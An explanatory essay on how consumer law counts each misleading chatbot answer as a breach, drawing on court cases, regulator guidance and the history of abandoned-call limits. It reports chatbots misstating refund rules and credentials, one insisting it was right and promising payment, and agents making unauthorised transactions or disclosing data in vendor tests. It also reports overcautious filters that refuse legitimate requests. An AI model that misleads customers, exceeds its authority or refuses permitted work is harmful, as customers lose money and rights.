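# Acceptable error rates for AI systems where consumer law treats every harmful interaction as a breach

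## Rules that count every breach, and systems that sometimes err

Consumer-protection law forbids firms to mislead customers, charge them more than they agreed to pay, or turn away people who have a right to the service. Much of this law applies customer by customer, so each person a firm misleads can count as a separate breach with its own maximum fine. This creates a difficulty when a firm lets a language model (an AI system that generates text) answer customers or act on their accounts, because language models get some conversations wrong and no known method guarantees an error rate of zero. Regulators in finance, telecoms and energy faced the same difficulty earlier with dialling machines, meters, fraud filters and clerks, and they did not all resolve it in the same way.

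### What the rules count

A conduct regime is a set of rules on how firms must treat their customers, with a regulator to enforce them. In New Zealand's compact regime, the Fair Trading Act 1986 bans misleading and deceptive conduct, and the Commerce Commission enforces the Act. News Wire's *Commerce Commission AI guidance for New Zealand businesses* (2026) reports that the Commission's November 2026 guidance on AI creates no new law. A firm can be liable under the Act if its chatbot promises a refund policy the firm does not offer, even if it bought the chatbot from an outside supplier. The maximum penalty for a business is NZ$600,000, and each breach may be penalised separately.

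Statutes differ in what they count as one breach, or contravention. The US law on interstate land sales makes every sale, lease or offer a separate violation (FindLaw). A US law against manipulating wholesale petroleum markets counts each day of a continuing violation separately (OpenJurist, *42 USC 17304*). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, can seek up to $53,088 (eCFR, *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts*) for each violation of certain rules, including the Telemarketing Sales Rule. The natural unit for telemarketing is the call, so a firm that breaks the rule on 1,000 calls faces a theoretical maximum penalty of about $53 million.

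For an automated system, the number of contraventions depends heavily on the unit used to count them. If a chatbot gives the same wrong answer for 30 days and 4,000 customers read it, that one mistake amounts to 30 contraventions counted by day or 4,000 counted by customer.

Many conduct rules also impose strict liability, meaning that a firm is responsible for a breach regardless of its intentions or how careful it was. Under such a rule, a firm cannot excuse a breach affecting one customer by showing that its system rarely makes errors.

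### Redress, breach and sanction

If a shop's chatbot tells a customer that she can return a sofa within 60 days when the limit is 14, and the shop refuses the return on day 30, three separate questions arise. Whether she gets her money back is a question of redress, which means remedying the harm by refund, correction or compensation. Whether the shop broke the law by misleading her is a question for a regulator or court, which may or may not make a finding of breach. Whether the shop then pays a fine is a question of sanction. People often confuse these questions and say that a regulator "allows" some error rate when it has only declined to fine.

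A regime can be strict at one of these layers and lenient at another. An American advertiser that deceives the public breaches the FTC Act, but the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit explains that the FTC normally cannot get a civil penalty unless the advertiser has also violated one of the agency's specific rules or an order that already binds it. A first offence therefore usually brings no fine.

The US consumer product safety statute, published on govinfo, grades penalties more finely. It reserves civil penalties for firms that knew, or should have known, what they were doing. It counts a separate violation for each product, but caps the total penalty for "any related series of violations" at $15 million before inflation. The per-product count does not apply to a retailer that had neither actual knowledge nor a warning from the regulator. Under the petroleum law, the court must weigh the seriousness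 of the violation and the violator's efforts to remedy the harm, so prompt redress can reduce the fine, though the breach still counts.

*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026), an article on accountability for AI, argues that absolute numbers matter in law rather than percentages, and that a single case matters. This fairly describes redress and findings of breach. It fits sanctions less well, because caps, knowledge requirements and judicial discretion all let the size of a fine depend on factors other than the number of breaches.

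The EU AI Act regulates AI by level of risk instead of counting every breach. It defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and it requires providers of high-risk systems to reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026, *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*). A provider can meet that requirement even if its system still harms some people. But the Act leaves EU consumer law in force, so having an acceptable remaining risk under the Act is no defence to a misled customer's claim under consumer law.

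### Why answers vary, and why some of them are wrong

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Two customers who type the same question can therefore get different answers.

Operators can reduce the randomness by lowering a setting called temperature. At zero, the software always takes the most probable token, but the answers can still differ. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that one model, given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, produced 80 different texts. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The differences arise because computers round numbers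 to a limited number of digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order depends on how many other users' requests the server is processing at that moment. When the researchers rewrote the calculation to keep the order fixed, all 1,000 texts were identical, but the model ran more slowly.

This kind of reproducibility is valuable in itself to a bank. *LLM Output Drift* (2025) treats varying outputs as a breach of audit requirements in finance. But a model can give the same wrong answer every time, and variation is often harmless, as either phrase about Feynman's birthplace would be acceptable. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) measured both effects in agents, meaning models that act through software tools. Across identical runs, the agents mostly picked the same tools in the same order but varied in the details they entered. Results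 were correct 90.2 per cent of the time when the choice of tools was stable and 61.2 per cent when it was not. Variation in the details was not significantly related to correctness.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces models' false statements to two stages of training. In the first stage, a model learns the statistical patterns of a huge body of text. Producing only valid statements is at least as hard as sorting valid statements from invalid ones, and the paper proves that a model's rate of false output is at least roughly twice its error rate on that sorting task. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern from which a model could infer them. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, we should expect a model at this stage to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. In the second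 stage, developers refine the model largely against tests that give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing raises the score.

Their result still allows for a system that states no falsehoods, such as one that always replies "I don't know." A firm could come close to this by having its chatbot pass every hard question to staff, though customers whom the chatbot keeps turning away may also have grounds to complain.

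A firm can write its refund rules into the model's standing instructions. In *PolicyGuard*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) tested how reliably models follow such instructions, using 50 simulated airline customer-service tasks and models from early 2026. With the airline's policy in its instructions, GPT 5.4 handled 46 per cent of the tasks correctly in all four attempts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 handled 72 per cent. When the researchers added a second model to read the conversation and block any booking change that skipped a required step, the figures rose to 58 and 78 per cent.

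On the 24 tasks where the right response was to refuse, every model with a checker refused every time. On the 26 tasks where the right response was to make a change, GPT 5.4 succeeded in all four attempts on only five, with or without the checker. A cruder filter that looked only at the proposed action, not the conversation, lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 72 to 58 per cent because it blocked legitimate requests. Filters can therefore replace wrongly granted requests with wrongly refused ones, and a conduct regime may count both as breaches.

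Newer models make fewer errors, and instructions still help them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results from workplace tests that the company deliberately made difficult, with ambiguous requests and confusing permissions. An instruction about when to stop and ask the user cut unauthorised transactions by GPT-5.6 Sol from 38.0 to 7.4 per cent. For the later GPT-6 Astra, the same instruction cut them from 6.8 to 4.3 per cent, but its rate of improper data disclosure hardly changed (4.3 per cent without the instruction, 4.5 with it). Rates in ordinary use should be far lower than these, though they are unlikely to be zero.

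Staff also misremember policies or guess when they ought to check, and Kalai and colleagues liken a model's bluffing to that of a student in an exam. Staff sometimes break rules knowingly too. In August 2026 a New Zealand court ordered the company behind The TV Shop to pay NZ$1,104,000 under the Fair Trading Act for conduct that included employees posting favourable reviews without disclosing who they worked for. The main difference with a chatbot is probably that its errors are more visible, because a written record of every conversation lets a firm, or a regulator with access to the record, count mistakes that would have gone unrecorded in a telephone call.

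### The arithmetic of a clean year

If a firm holds N conversations a year and each has a probability p of containing a contravention, the expected number of contraventions is N × p. If the errors are independent, the probability of a year with none is (1 − p)^N.

| Conversations a year | Error rate per conversation | Expected contraventions | Chance of a year with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 per cent | 1 | 37 per cent |
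| 10,000 | 0.1 per cent | 10 | about 0.005 per cent |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 per cent | 100 | effectively nil |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 per cent | 1,000 | effectively nil |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 20 million | 0.05 | 95 per cent |

An error rate of 0.1 per cent means 99.9 per cent accuracy, which most people would call good service. When OpenAI measured answers on real ChatGPT traffic in August 2025, 4.8 per cent of those from its reasoning model gpt-5-thinking contained at least one major false claim, as did 20.6 per cent of those from the older GPT-4o. General questions differ from customer service, and models have improved since, but the rates in the table are still demanding. Even these rates produce hundreds of contraventions in a million conversations. A firm with that many conversations a year would need an error rate of about one in 20 million to have a 95 per cent chance of a year without a contravention,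 and it would have to test an enormous sample to show that it had reached that rate.

The figures overstate the problem because they assume that every error is a contravention. A chatbot that misspells a street name has probably broken no rule. Multiplying the number of contraventions by the maximum penalty also gives only an upper limit. A thousand contraventions at NZ$600,000 each would come to NZ$600 million, but The TV Shop's penalty, for a whole range of conduct, was less than twice the maximum for a single breach. *How the FTC Calculates Monetary Civil Penalties for Rule Violations* (National Law Review, 2026) likewise describes the $53,088 as the most the agency can seek in litigation.

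The table also shows that two people can describe the same system in opposite terms and both be correct. In its first row, the chance that a given conversation goes wrong is one in 10,000, and the chance that at least one conversation goes wrong during the year is 63 per cent. Gasiola and colleagues make this point about the AI Act, which does not define "probability", and warn that firms may choose whichever reading puts their system in a lower risk class. An error rate therefore means little unless its author states what it counts and over what period.

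### Scattered errors and shared ones

The last column of the table assumes that errors are independent, and real errors often are not. Two firms might each have a million conversations a year. At one, the model errs at random in one conversation in 1,000. At the other, the model makes no errors unless someone loads an out-of-date fee schedule, which has a one in ten chance of happening in any year and leads 10,000 customers to read the wrong fee before anyone notices. Both firms can expect an average of 1,000 contraventions a year. The first will have close to 1,000 every year, while the second will have none in about nine years out of ten and 10,000 in the other.

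Language models err in both ways. Kalai and colleagues asked one model for a researcher's birthday three times and got three different dates, all wrong. Asked how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK", it replied "2" or "3" in ten separate trials, when the answer is one. The wrong answers varied more for the birthday, but both errors depended on the question, and anyone who asked would have got a wrong answer. The airline tests show the same pattern. With its checker, GPT 5.4 succeeded in 44 per cent of single attempts at the tasks that required a change. If each attempt had been an independent draw at that rate, it would have succeeded four times in a row on about 4 per cent of the tasks. It did so on 19 per cent, which means that successes and failures clustered by task.

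Shared errors are in some ways easier to deal with. One well-chosen test question can expose the fault and one correction can end it. If the firm keeps records, it can list the affected customers and pay them all. To find scattered errors, somebody has to read conversations. But a shared error does its damage quickly, and unlike scattered errors, it raises the legal question of whether 10,000 customers who read the same wrong fee amount to 10,000 contraventions or one. The product safety statute's cap on a related series of violations is a compromise between those answers. Making a model's output perfectly reproducible, as Thinking Machines Lab did, would remove some scattered errors and turn others into shared ones.

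### Five responses to unavoidable error

Regulators and legislators who accepted that some process would never be free of error have responded in five main ways, sometimes combining them:

1. They set a numerical limit on the share of cases that may go wrong, as the US and British regulators did at three per cent for abandoned calls, in which a dialling machine rings someone and no agent is free to speak.
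2. They write a tolerance into the rule, so that a small deviation from the exact requirement counts as compliance and no breach occurs.
3. They check a random sample and pass or fail the whole batch on the number of errors in it, a method known as acceptance sampling.
4. They fix a price for each failure, which the firm pays to the affected customer whether or not it was careless.
5. They examine the firm's procedures. In its strongest form this gives the firm a procedural defence: a firm that erred by accident, despite reasonable procedures against the error, is not liable for it.

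## One wrong answer to one customer: UPC Magyarország, Air Canada and the CMA's guidance

The EU's ban on misleading consumers uses none of these five devices. It comes from a 2005 directive, which each member state has to write into its own law, and it sets neither a permitted share of errors nor a tolerance. In *UPC Magyarország* (2015), the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, considered whether a single clerical error affecting a single customer is enough to break the ban.

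### A wrong date from a cable company

A Hungarian named Szabó wanted to leave his cable television company, UPC, at the end of the period he had already paid for. His annual invoice did not state that period, so in April 2010 he asked UPC. UPC replied that it ran from 11 January 2010 to 10 February 2011. It actually ended on 10 January 2011, and the wrong month was a typing error. Szabó asked UPC to end the contract on 10 February. UPC stopped the service on 14 February and billed him HUF 5,243 (about €20) for the extra weeks, during which he was also paying another provider.

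The Budapest consumer inspectorate fined UPC HUF 25,000, a little under five times what the mistake had cost Szabó. A Budapest court cancelled the fine, reasoning that an isolated error about one client is not a "practice", that UPC had not meant to mislead anyone, and that Szabó could have found the right date elsewhere. The consumer authority appealed to Hungary's supreme court, which asked the Court of Justice how to read the directive.

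The Court of Justice sided with the authority. The directive defines a commercial practice as "any act, omission, course of conduct or representation" by a trader that is directly connected with promoting, selling or supplying a product, and this includes after-sales service. Nothing in the definition requires the act to recur or to affect more than one person. The court also reasoned that, since the directive sets no threshold for frequency or number of victims, reading one into it would make it unclear where the ban begins. It added that a threshold would require customers to prove that the firm had harmed other people, which they can rarely do. The second reason is weaker when a regulator brings the case and can demand the firm's chat logs, but the first applies equally to chatbots and clerks. Lexgo's *ECJ further extends scope of Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* notes that the court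 went against the opinion of its adviser, Advocate General Wahl, so the point was open to argument.

The court also held that intention was irrelevant, because the directive lets authorities act without proof of intention, negligence or actual loss. The small size of the bill was irrelevant too. It also didn't matter that Szabó could have checked the date, because the directive presumes that the customer is the weaker party and knows less than the firm.

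UPC's last defence was professional diligence, the skill and care that customers can reasonably expect of a trader. The directive's general clause bans a practice that both falls short of professional diligence and distorts consumers' decisions. Misleading practices have their own article, and a practice that meets its conditions is unlawful without any separate inquiry into diligence. The Court of Justice of the European Union had already settled this in *Judgment in Case C-435/11. CHS Tour Services GmbH v Team4 Travel GmbH* (2013).

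On this reading, each misleading answer from a chatbot is a separate misleading practice, and the firm's correct answers do not affect whether it broke the law, though they can affect the penalty. The directive leaves penalties to the member states but requires them to be effective, proportionate and dissuasive. The court said national systems may weigh frequency, intention and the degree of harm, and it left the Hungarian court to judge whether the consequences for UPC were proportionate.

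### Which errors count

Under the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Trento Sviluppo v AGCM* (2013), a statement is a misleading practice only if it is false or likely to deceive and is also likely to lead the average consumer to a transactional decision that he would not otherwise have taken. A transactional decision is one directly related to whether to buy, and in Szabó's case the court applied this to the choice of a date for ending a contract. A chatbot probably doesn't commit a misleading practice by giving the wrong year for the firm's founding, but it almost certainly does by giving the wrong last day for cancelling.

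The average consumer is a legal standard, a person who is "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". The test therefore does not depend on whether a particular customer believed the answer. Misleading one unusually credulous customer is not enough for a breach, and a firm can be in breach even if the customer who complained saw through the mistake. The word "likely" also allows a regulator to act on an answer before it has cost anyone money.

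A firm measuring its rate of contraventions should therefore look for errors about prices, dates, product features and customers' rights. Customers probably ask a service chatbot about little else, so excluding harmless errors may reduce the count less than expected.

### Air Canada's chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, and it replied that a customer who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page with the opposite rule, that the airline accepts no such requests after travel. Moffatt bought flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back, and applied for the reduction within a week. In February 2023, after months of emails, an employee conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline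 had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot, but the airline still did not refund the difference.

Moffatt took the claim to a small-claims body in British Columbia. In the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, rejected each of the airline's defences:

- Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission", because it treated the chatbot as a separate legal person when it was only a part of the airline's website.
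- It argued that the correct rule was on another page. Rivers answered that the airline had not explained why that page deserved more trust than the chatbot, or why customers should check one part of a website against another.
- It relied on the terms of its tariff but did not supply them.
- It pointed to a C$200 coupon that it had offered. Moffatt had not accepted it.

The legal ground was negligent misrepresentation. This requires that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care and negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result. The negligence requirement separates this case from UPC's, because a Canadian firm that took reasonable care over its chatbot's accuracy could in principle defeat the claim.

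Air Canada did not use it. The airline did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it ran, so the decision does not establish that a language model wrote the reply. Rivers had no evidence about testing or monitoring, and found a lack of reasonable care mainly by rejecting the argument about the other page. It is still unclear how a firm with good test records would fare, though a tribunal that infers carelessness from a contradiction on the firm's own website would be hard to persuade.

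Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, the difference between the price paid and the bereavement fare. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02. The calculation contains two C$10 errors, both in the airline's favour, so on the tribunal's own figures the damages should have been C$670.88.

The order gave redress to only one customer. No regulator took part, the airline paid no fine, and the tribunal made no finding about anyone else who had read the same answer. To get redress, any other customer would have had to notice the error, keep a screenshot as Moffatt did, and bring a claim. Such a private right corrects only the errors that customers pursue, so it gives a firm little reason to measure the rest.

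### The CMA's guidance

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law in the UK, has taken the same view of responsibility as Rivers. In *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), published on 9 March, it told businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied it. A firm that breaks consumer law could face a fine of up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover and might have to compensate customers. The maximum fine therefore depends on the size of the firm, whereas the New Zealand and American maximums are fixed sums for each breach.

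Much of the guidance concerns procedure. The CMA expects a firm to test an agent before launch, improve it if the results are poor, and tell customers that they are dealing with AI if that might affect their decisions. Once the agent is running, someone with appropriate experience should regularly read its exchanges with customers and any complaints. If the agent goes wrong, the firm should correct it quickly, especially if it deals with large numbers of people or with vulnerable ones. In one example, an agent does not always apply the firm's extended returns policy when it decides on refunds, and the CMA advises the firm to refine the prompts and workflows without delay.

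In its guidance, the CMA does not say how many conversations a reviewer should read, how quickly a firm must correct errors, or what rate of wrong refund decisions it would accept. It also mentions no defence for a firm that followed all of its recommendations.

The CMA's guidance is also ambiguous about when the breach happens. It warns that a firm that is slow to fix a problem "may end up breaking the law", which suggests that the delay is the breach. It then adds that the firm is responsible if an agent does something illegal, which suggests that the first wrong answer is already a breach. A cautious firm should assume the second reading, under which testing and monitoring would reduce the number of breaches, and perhaps the CMA's interest in them, but would not excuse any. The comparison with employees supports this reading, since UPC was held responsible for a typing error that an employee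 had presumably made.

### Rulings on wrong chatbot answers since 2025

The most detailed judgment on a language model so far comes from Germany. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer association, sued Aesthetify, a beauty treatment company whose managing directors are two doctors known publicly as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. When asked in April 2025 whether the two were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, the company's chatbot said yes. It answered two further questions with specialist titles that do not exist. Neither man had completed specialist training. Aesthetify said its contractor had trained the chatbot only on the company's web pages and FAQs, which made no such claim.

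Aesthetify switched the chatbot off when it received the association's warning letter. It then instructed the chatbot to respond neutrally to questions containing the word *Facharzt* (specialist doctor) and added a filter to suppress that word in the answers. But it refused to sign an undertaking, backed by a penalty, not to repeat the claims.

On 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled for the association. It held that the chatbot's answers were Aesthetify's own commercial conduct, because the company had deployed the chatbot and could control it, as the quick repair had shown. It made no difference that nobody can trace how such a system reaches a given answer. Aesthetify also argued that it could not have foreseen the error. The court replied that this defence applies to breaches by others, such as sellers on an online marketplace, and would have failed anyway, because patients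 were bound to ask about the doctors' qualifications and the company could easily have installed the filter before launch.

Aesthetify claimed that the average consumer knows chatbots make mistakes and checks what they say. The court found no such general awareness, and thought that many consumers trust a computer's answer more because they think machines make fewer mistakes than people. It added that a company would hardly have installed a chatbot if it expected customers to distrust it. The court did not decide whether a firm is also responsible for errors that a user provokes with leading questions. It allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, and CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) lists the judgment as not final.

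The court issued an injunction despite the repair, because in German law one breach raises a presumption that the firm will repeat it, and normally only an undertaking backed by a penalty removes that presumption. A filter on one word also has a drawback that the judgment does not discuss. It presumably stops the chatbot from truthfully telling patients which of the clinic's other doctors are specialists.

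A month later another German court rejected a similar argument from Google, holding it liable for the AI summaries above its search results even though users can check them for themselves. Schneier and Sanders (2026) welcome the ruling in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* But according to TCI's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries*, it rests on the right of companies to stop false factual claims about them, which limits its reach into consumer law.

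A Chinese court reached the opposite result. In June 2025 a user asked a chatbot app about university admissions and got the wrong address for a campus. The chatbot insisted that it was right, promised ¥100,000 if it was not, and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. The user sued there and lost in January 2026. According to Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, the court treated the app as a service and not a product, which ruled out strict product liability, and held that the provider was not liable for an error unless it was at fault. The promise did not bind the company, because a chatbot cannot declare its provider's intentions.

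In September 2026 China's Supreme People's Court made ordinary fault liability the general rule for harm caused by AI, unless existing law provides otherwise. Zhao reports in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that the court wanted to avoid discouraging a young industry with excessive liability. Judges are to consider how far the parties could foresee and control the risk and what they did to prevent harm.

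The Hangzhou and Hamm cases differ partly in what the chatbots were describing. The Hangzhou app answered questions on any subject, and the campus in that case belonged to someone else, whereas Aesthetify's chatbot described Aesthetify's own business. A court might be less forgiving of a Chinese retailer whose chatbot misstated the retailer's own returns policy.

### Where a firm's care makes a difference

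In China and in a Canadian negligence claim, a firm's precautions bear on whether it is liable, while under EU law on misleading practices they affect only the sanction. The directive's general clause is an exception, because a breach of it requires a lack of professional diligence. That clause might cover a chatbot that never states anything false but keeps redirecting customers without helping them, and evidence of careful testing could then decide whether the firm had broken the law.

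Care also matters under the German injunction, where Aesthetify faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each further culpable contravention. If the filter failed in a way no careful operator could have prevented, the false answer would still be unlawful, but the company should avoid the fine.

DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes AB 316, a 2025 California law that bars defendants in civil cases from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. Defendants may still present evidence on causation and foreseeability, so a firm can still try to show that it could not have anticipated the error, though Aesthetify failed to show this.

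### From breach to enforcement

Nobody is obliged to pursue a practice just because it is a breach. The directive requires member states to have effective means of enforcement, but it leaves courts and authorities to decide, taking the public interest into account, whether they need to order a firm to stop. The outcome can also depend heavily on who receives the complaint. Hungary's telecommunications regulator rejected a complaint from Szabó, while the consumer inspectorate fined UPC over the same wrong date.

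Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, investigated the AI companies DeepSeek and Mistral and the chatbot service NOVA AI over whether they had adequately warned users about hallucinations, the false statements that language models produce. DeepSeek's earlier notice had described its replies as "for reference only", with no Italian translation. According to GALA's *Transparency of information and generative artificial intelligence*, the company argued that no method eliminates hallucinations and that it had met its duties of diligence by improving its data and letting the model consult outside sources. The authority accepted commitments instead of ruling on that argument. DeepSeek promised a permanent banner in Italian, a further warning on legal, medical and financial questions, and technical work to reduce errors. The authority closed all three cases without finding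 an infringement and acknowledged that current technology cannot prevent hallucinations entirely (Italian Competition Authority, 2026).

This is the closest any of these regulators has come to accepting a residual error rate, and the regulator gave no figure. It also concerned a failure to warn, which a banner can fix, whereas a shop whose chatbot misstates its refund terms faces a different charge. The reasoning in the Moffatt and Hamm decisions suggests that a general notice to check the answers would do little to protect the shop, although neither deals with such a notice.

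In the United States, a federal regulator has issued strict warnings about chatbot errors, but there is little federal activity to back them up. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) reported in 2023 that all ten of the largest commercial banks used chatbots. Its *Chatbots in consumer finance* drew on customers' complaints about wrong answers and "doom loops" with no way to reach a person, and warned that a wrong answer may break federal law where the law requires accurate information. An endnote said that the report imposed no obligations. The CFPB's *Semi-Annual Report Spring 2025* describes withdrawing nearly 70 guidance documents and continuing only matters that fit the bureau's new priorities. Its staff fell from 1,700 to about 1,300 by December 2025, according to the law firm Covington's *Funding haze and deregulatory pursuits* (2026), which forecasts weaker enforcement. Berry's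 *CFPB will no longer publish consumer complaint narratives* (2026) adds that the bureau plans to stop publishing customers' own accounts, the kind of evidence the chatbot report used, because it considers them one-sided. Some states are moving the other way. Pape's *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026) contrasts federal banking agencies, which have left AI agents outside their guidance, with state attorneys general who want Congress to do the opposite. From January 2027, businesses in California must try to connect a customer stuck with a chatbot to a person within 15 minutes, or else call back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). As of June 2026, DLA Piper knew of no American court that had decided a case like Moffatt's.

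## Abandoned calls: the three per cent limit in the United States and Britain

Telemarketing regulators in the United States and Britain both set a three per cent limit on abandoned calls, which reach someone when no agent is free. The Court of Justice of the European Union, by contrast, refused to read a threshold into the ban on misleading customers. An American firm that stays within the three per cent limit and meets three other conditions is safe from liability. Many British firms thought they had the same protection, but their regulator told them in 2016 that they had never had it.

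### Why a dialler rings too many people

Many sales calls go unanswered, so an agent who dials by hand spends much of the day waiting. A predictive dialler cuts the waiting by ringing several people for each free agent. It keeps sampling how many calls people answer and sets its dialling speed accordingly.

Suppose that ten agents are free and that one person in four answers the phone. If the dialler rings a batch of 40 numbers at once, ten people answer on average, which is enough to keep every agent busy. But in about 42 per cent of batches more than ten people answer, and about 11 per cent of all the people who pick up find no agent. If the dialler rings only 20 numbers, more than ten people answer in about 0.4 per cent of batches, but half the agents are idle on average. It can guarantee everyone an agent only by ringing no more than ten numbers, which keeps two or three agents busy on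 average. Real diallers stagger their calls and predict when agents will finish, which improves these figures without removing the trade-off. A firm can therefore avoid abandoned calls entirely if it pays for idle staff.

When too many people answer, the dialler hangs up or leaves the line silent until an agent is free. The FTC's *Telemarketing Sales Rule* (2003), which sets out and explains the American rule, treats both as abandoned calls. It records complaints from people who struggled to reach the phone and found nobody there, and from others who wondered whether a burglar was checking if they were at home.

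### Answering machine detection

Between 30 and 50 per cent of a typical call centre's outgoing calls reach answering machines, according to *Tackling abandoned and silent calls* (2010) by Ofcom, the British communications regulator. To avoid passing these calls to agents, many firms use answering machine detection, software that analyses the first sounds on the line and classifies the call as answered by a person or a machine. One of its main cues is the length of the greeting, because most people say "hello" and wait, while most recorded greetings last well over two seconds. If the software classifies the call as answered by a machine, the dialler hangs up.

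When the software classifies a machine as a person, a false negative, it wastes a few seconds of an agent's time. When it classifies a person as a machine, a false positive, the dialler hangs up, usually without playing any message, and the person gets a silent call. The firm could reduce false positives by giving the software more time to classify each call, but then everyone who answers would have to wait longer to hear a voice.

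False positives are also hard for the firm to see. The dialler logs each one as a call it correctly ended on reaching a machine, so a firm can make thousands of silent calls without any appearing in its records. Ofcom found that many users of the software did not know how accurate it was.

The errors are also unevenly distributed. A person whose way of answering resembles a recording is likely to be misclassified again on the next call, and the dialler keeps trying because it has logged that nobody was in. Figures from about 2005 suggested that 5 per cent of the British population received 35 per cent of all silent calls, and 10 per cent received 60 per cent.

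### The American safe harbour

Since 1995 the Telemarketing Sales Rule had required callers to promptly identify the seller and what was being sold. In January 2002 the FTC proposed to treat every abandoned call as a breach of that duty, since a caller who hangs up discloses neither. Telemarketers replied that this would amount to a ban on predictive diallers.

The final rule of 2003 kept the ban and made it explicit. A telemarketer abandons a call if it fails to connect the person who answers to a sales representative within two seconds of the end of the person's greeting. The FTC then added a safe harbour, a rule that shields a firm from liability if it meets stated conditions. There were four:

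1. The firm uses technology that ensures it abandons no more than three per cent of the calls that people answer, measured per day and per calling campaign.
2. It lets the phone ring for at least 15 seconds or four rings before giving up.
3. If no representative is available within the two seconds, it promptly plays a recorded message with the seller's name and telephone number.
4. It keeps records that show it met the other three conditions.

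The conditions after the first one limit the harm that each abandoned call does. The recorded message tells the person that a company was calling and whom to ring to make it stop. The FTC thought that silence frightened people more than delay. The record-keeping condition responded to problems with the industry trade association's voluntary limit of five per cent, which some firms routinely exceeded and the association said it had trouble enforcing.

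Consumer groups and law enforcement officials wanted a limit of zero. The state attorneys general compared an abandoned call to a prank call. The FTC accepted that the calls were abusive but decided that a total ban "would not strike the proper balance", because it would also rule out a technology that cut telemarketers' costs substantially. One industry group argued that customers shared in the savings through lower prices. The FTC also expected the national do-not-call registry, which it created in the same rule, to reduce unwanted calls.

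Regulators chose three per cent rather than some other low figure mostly because of what firms could achieve. Industry bodies asked for five per cent or no limit. Two telemarketers said about three per cent was realistic, and a maker of diallers urged the FTC not to go lower. California's utilities regulator had concluded in June 2002 that most responsible users were already at or near three per cent, or could get there with little reprogramming. Nobody appears to have estimated how much harm the calls did at two, three or five per cent, so the figure is best understood as a compromise based on existing practice.

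The safe harbour is generous to firms on breach, sanction and redress. In one passage the FTC says that it will refrain from enforcement, and in another that a firm meeting the conditions "will not be deemed to have violated" the ban. The second protection is broader, because state attorneys general and private persons can also sue under the same statute. A person who answers the phone and hears a recording gets no compensation. The National Consumers League, a campaign group, later contrasted this with airlines, which may overbook their flights but must compensate the passengers they turn away.

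A firm outside the safe harbour loses its protection for every abandoned call, so the number of violations can be very large. A company that had abandoned more than 46 million calls agreed in 2008 to a penalty of $3 million, but the government suspended all but $180,000, or about 0.4 cents a call, because the company could not pay. Several of the cases listed in the FTC's *Telemarketing Sales Rule* (2008) involved firms that sent out millions of recorded messages with no representative for anyone to speak to. The list is therefore a poor guide to how the FTC would treat a firm with an abandonment rate of four per cent.

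### From one day to 30

The daily measure caused trouble for firms with short calling lists. A campaign may have a long-run abandonment rate of two per cent. If people answer 50 of its calls in a day, the three per cent limit is 1.5 calls, so the campaign exceeds it by abandoning two. If each answered call has the same independent chance of being abandoned, that happens on about 26 per cent of days. A campaign with the same long-run rate and 1,000 answered calls a day exceeds the limit only if it abandons 31 or more, which happens on about 1 per cent of days.

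The two campaigns treat the people they ring equally well, but the small one breaks the limit about 20 times as often. The small campaign would need a true rate of about 0.3 per cent, a tenth of the legal limit, to break it on only 1 per cent of days. The real difference is probably larger, because abandoned calls bunch together when several agents are busy at once, and a spike late in the afternoon leaves no time to bring the day's average down.

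Firms with short lists could dial by hand, slow their diallers or stop running small campaigns. Community newspapers complained that they suffered most. Larger companies said the rule discouraged them from ringing only the people likely to be interested. In 2004 the trade association petitioned for a longer measurement period, and in 2008 the FTC let firms measure the rate over 30 days, or over the whole campaign if it was shorter. Over 30 days, the campaign with 50 answered calls a day has 1,500 and may abandon 45 of them. If its true abandonment rate is two per cent, its chance of exceeding the limit is less than 0.5 per cent.

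Consumer groups opposed the change and again asked for a limit of zero. The National Consumers League argued that the daily test was useful because it forced firms to watch their diallers closely. It thought it would be good if some firms had to go back to manual dialling, which abandons nobody. One member of the public warned that an irresponsible firm could break the law for a month before anyone could hold it to account. Another objected that the industry had offered little empirical evidence. The FTC replied that the argument for the change needed only "a rudimentary understanding of statistical theory".

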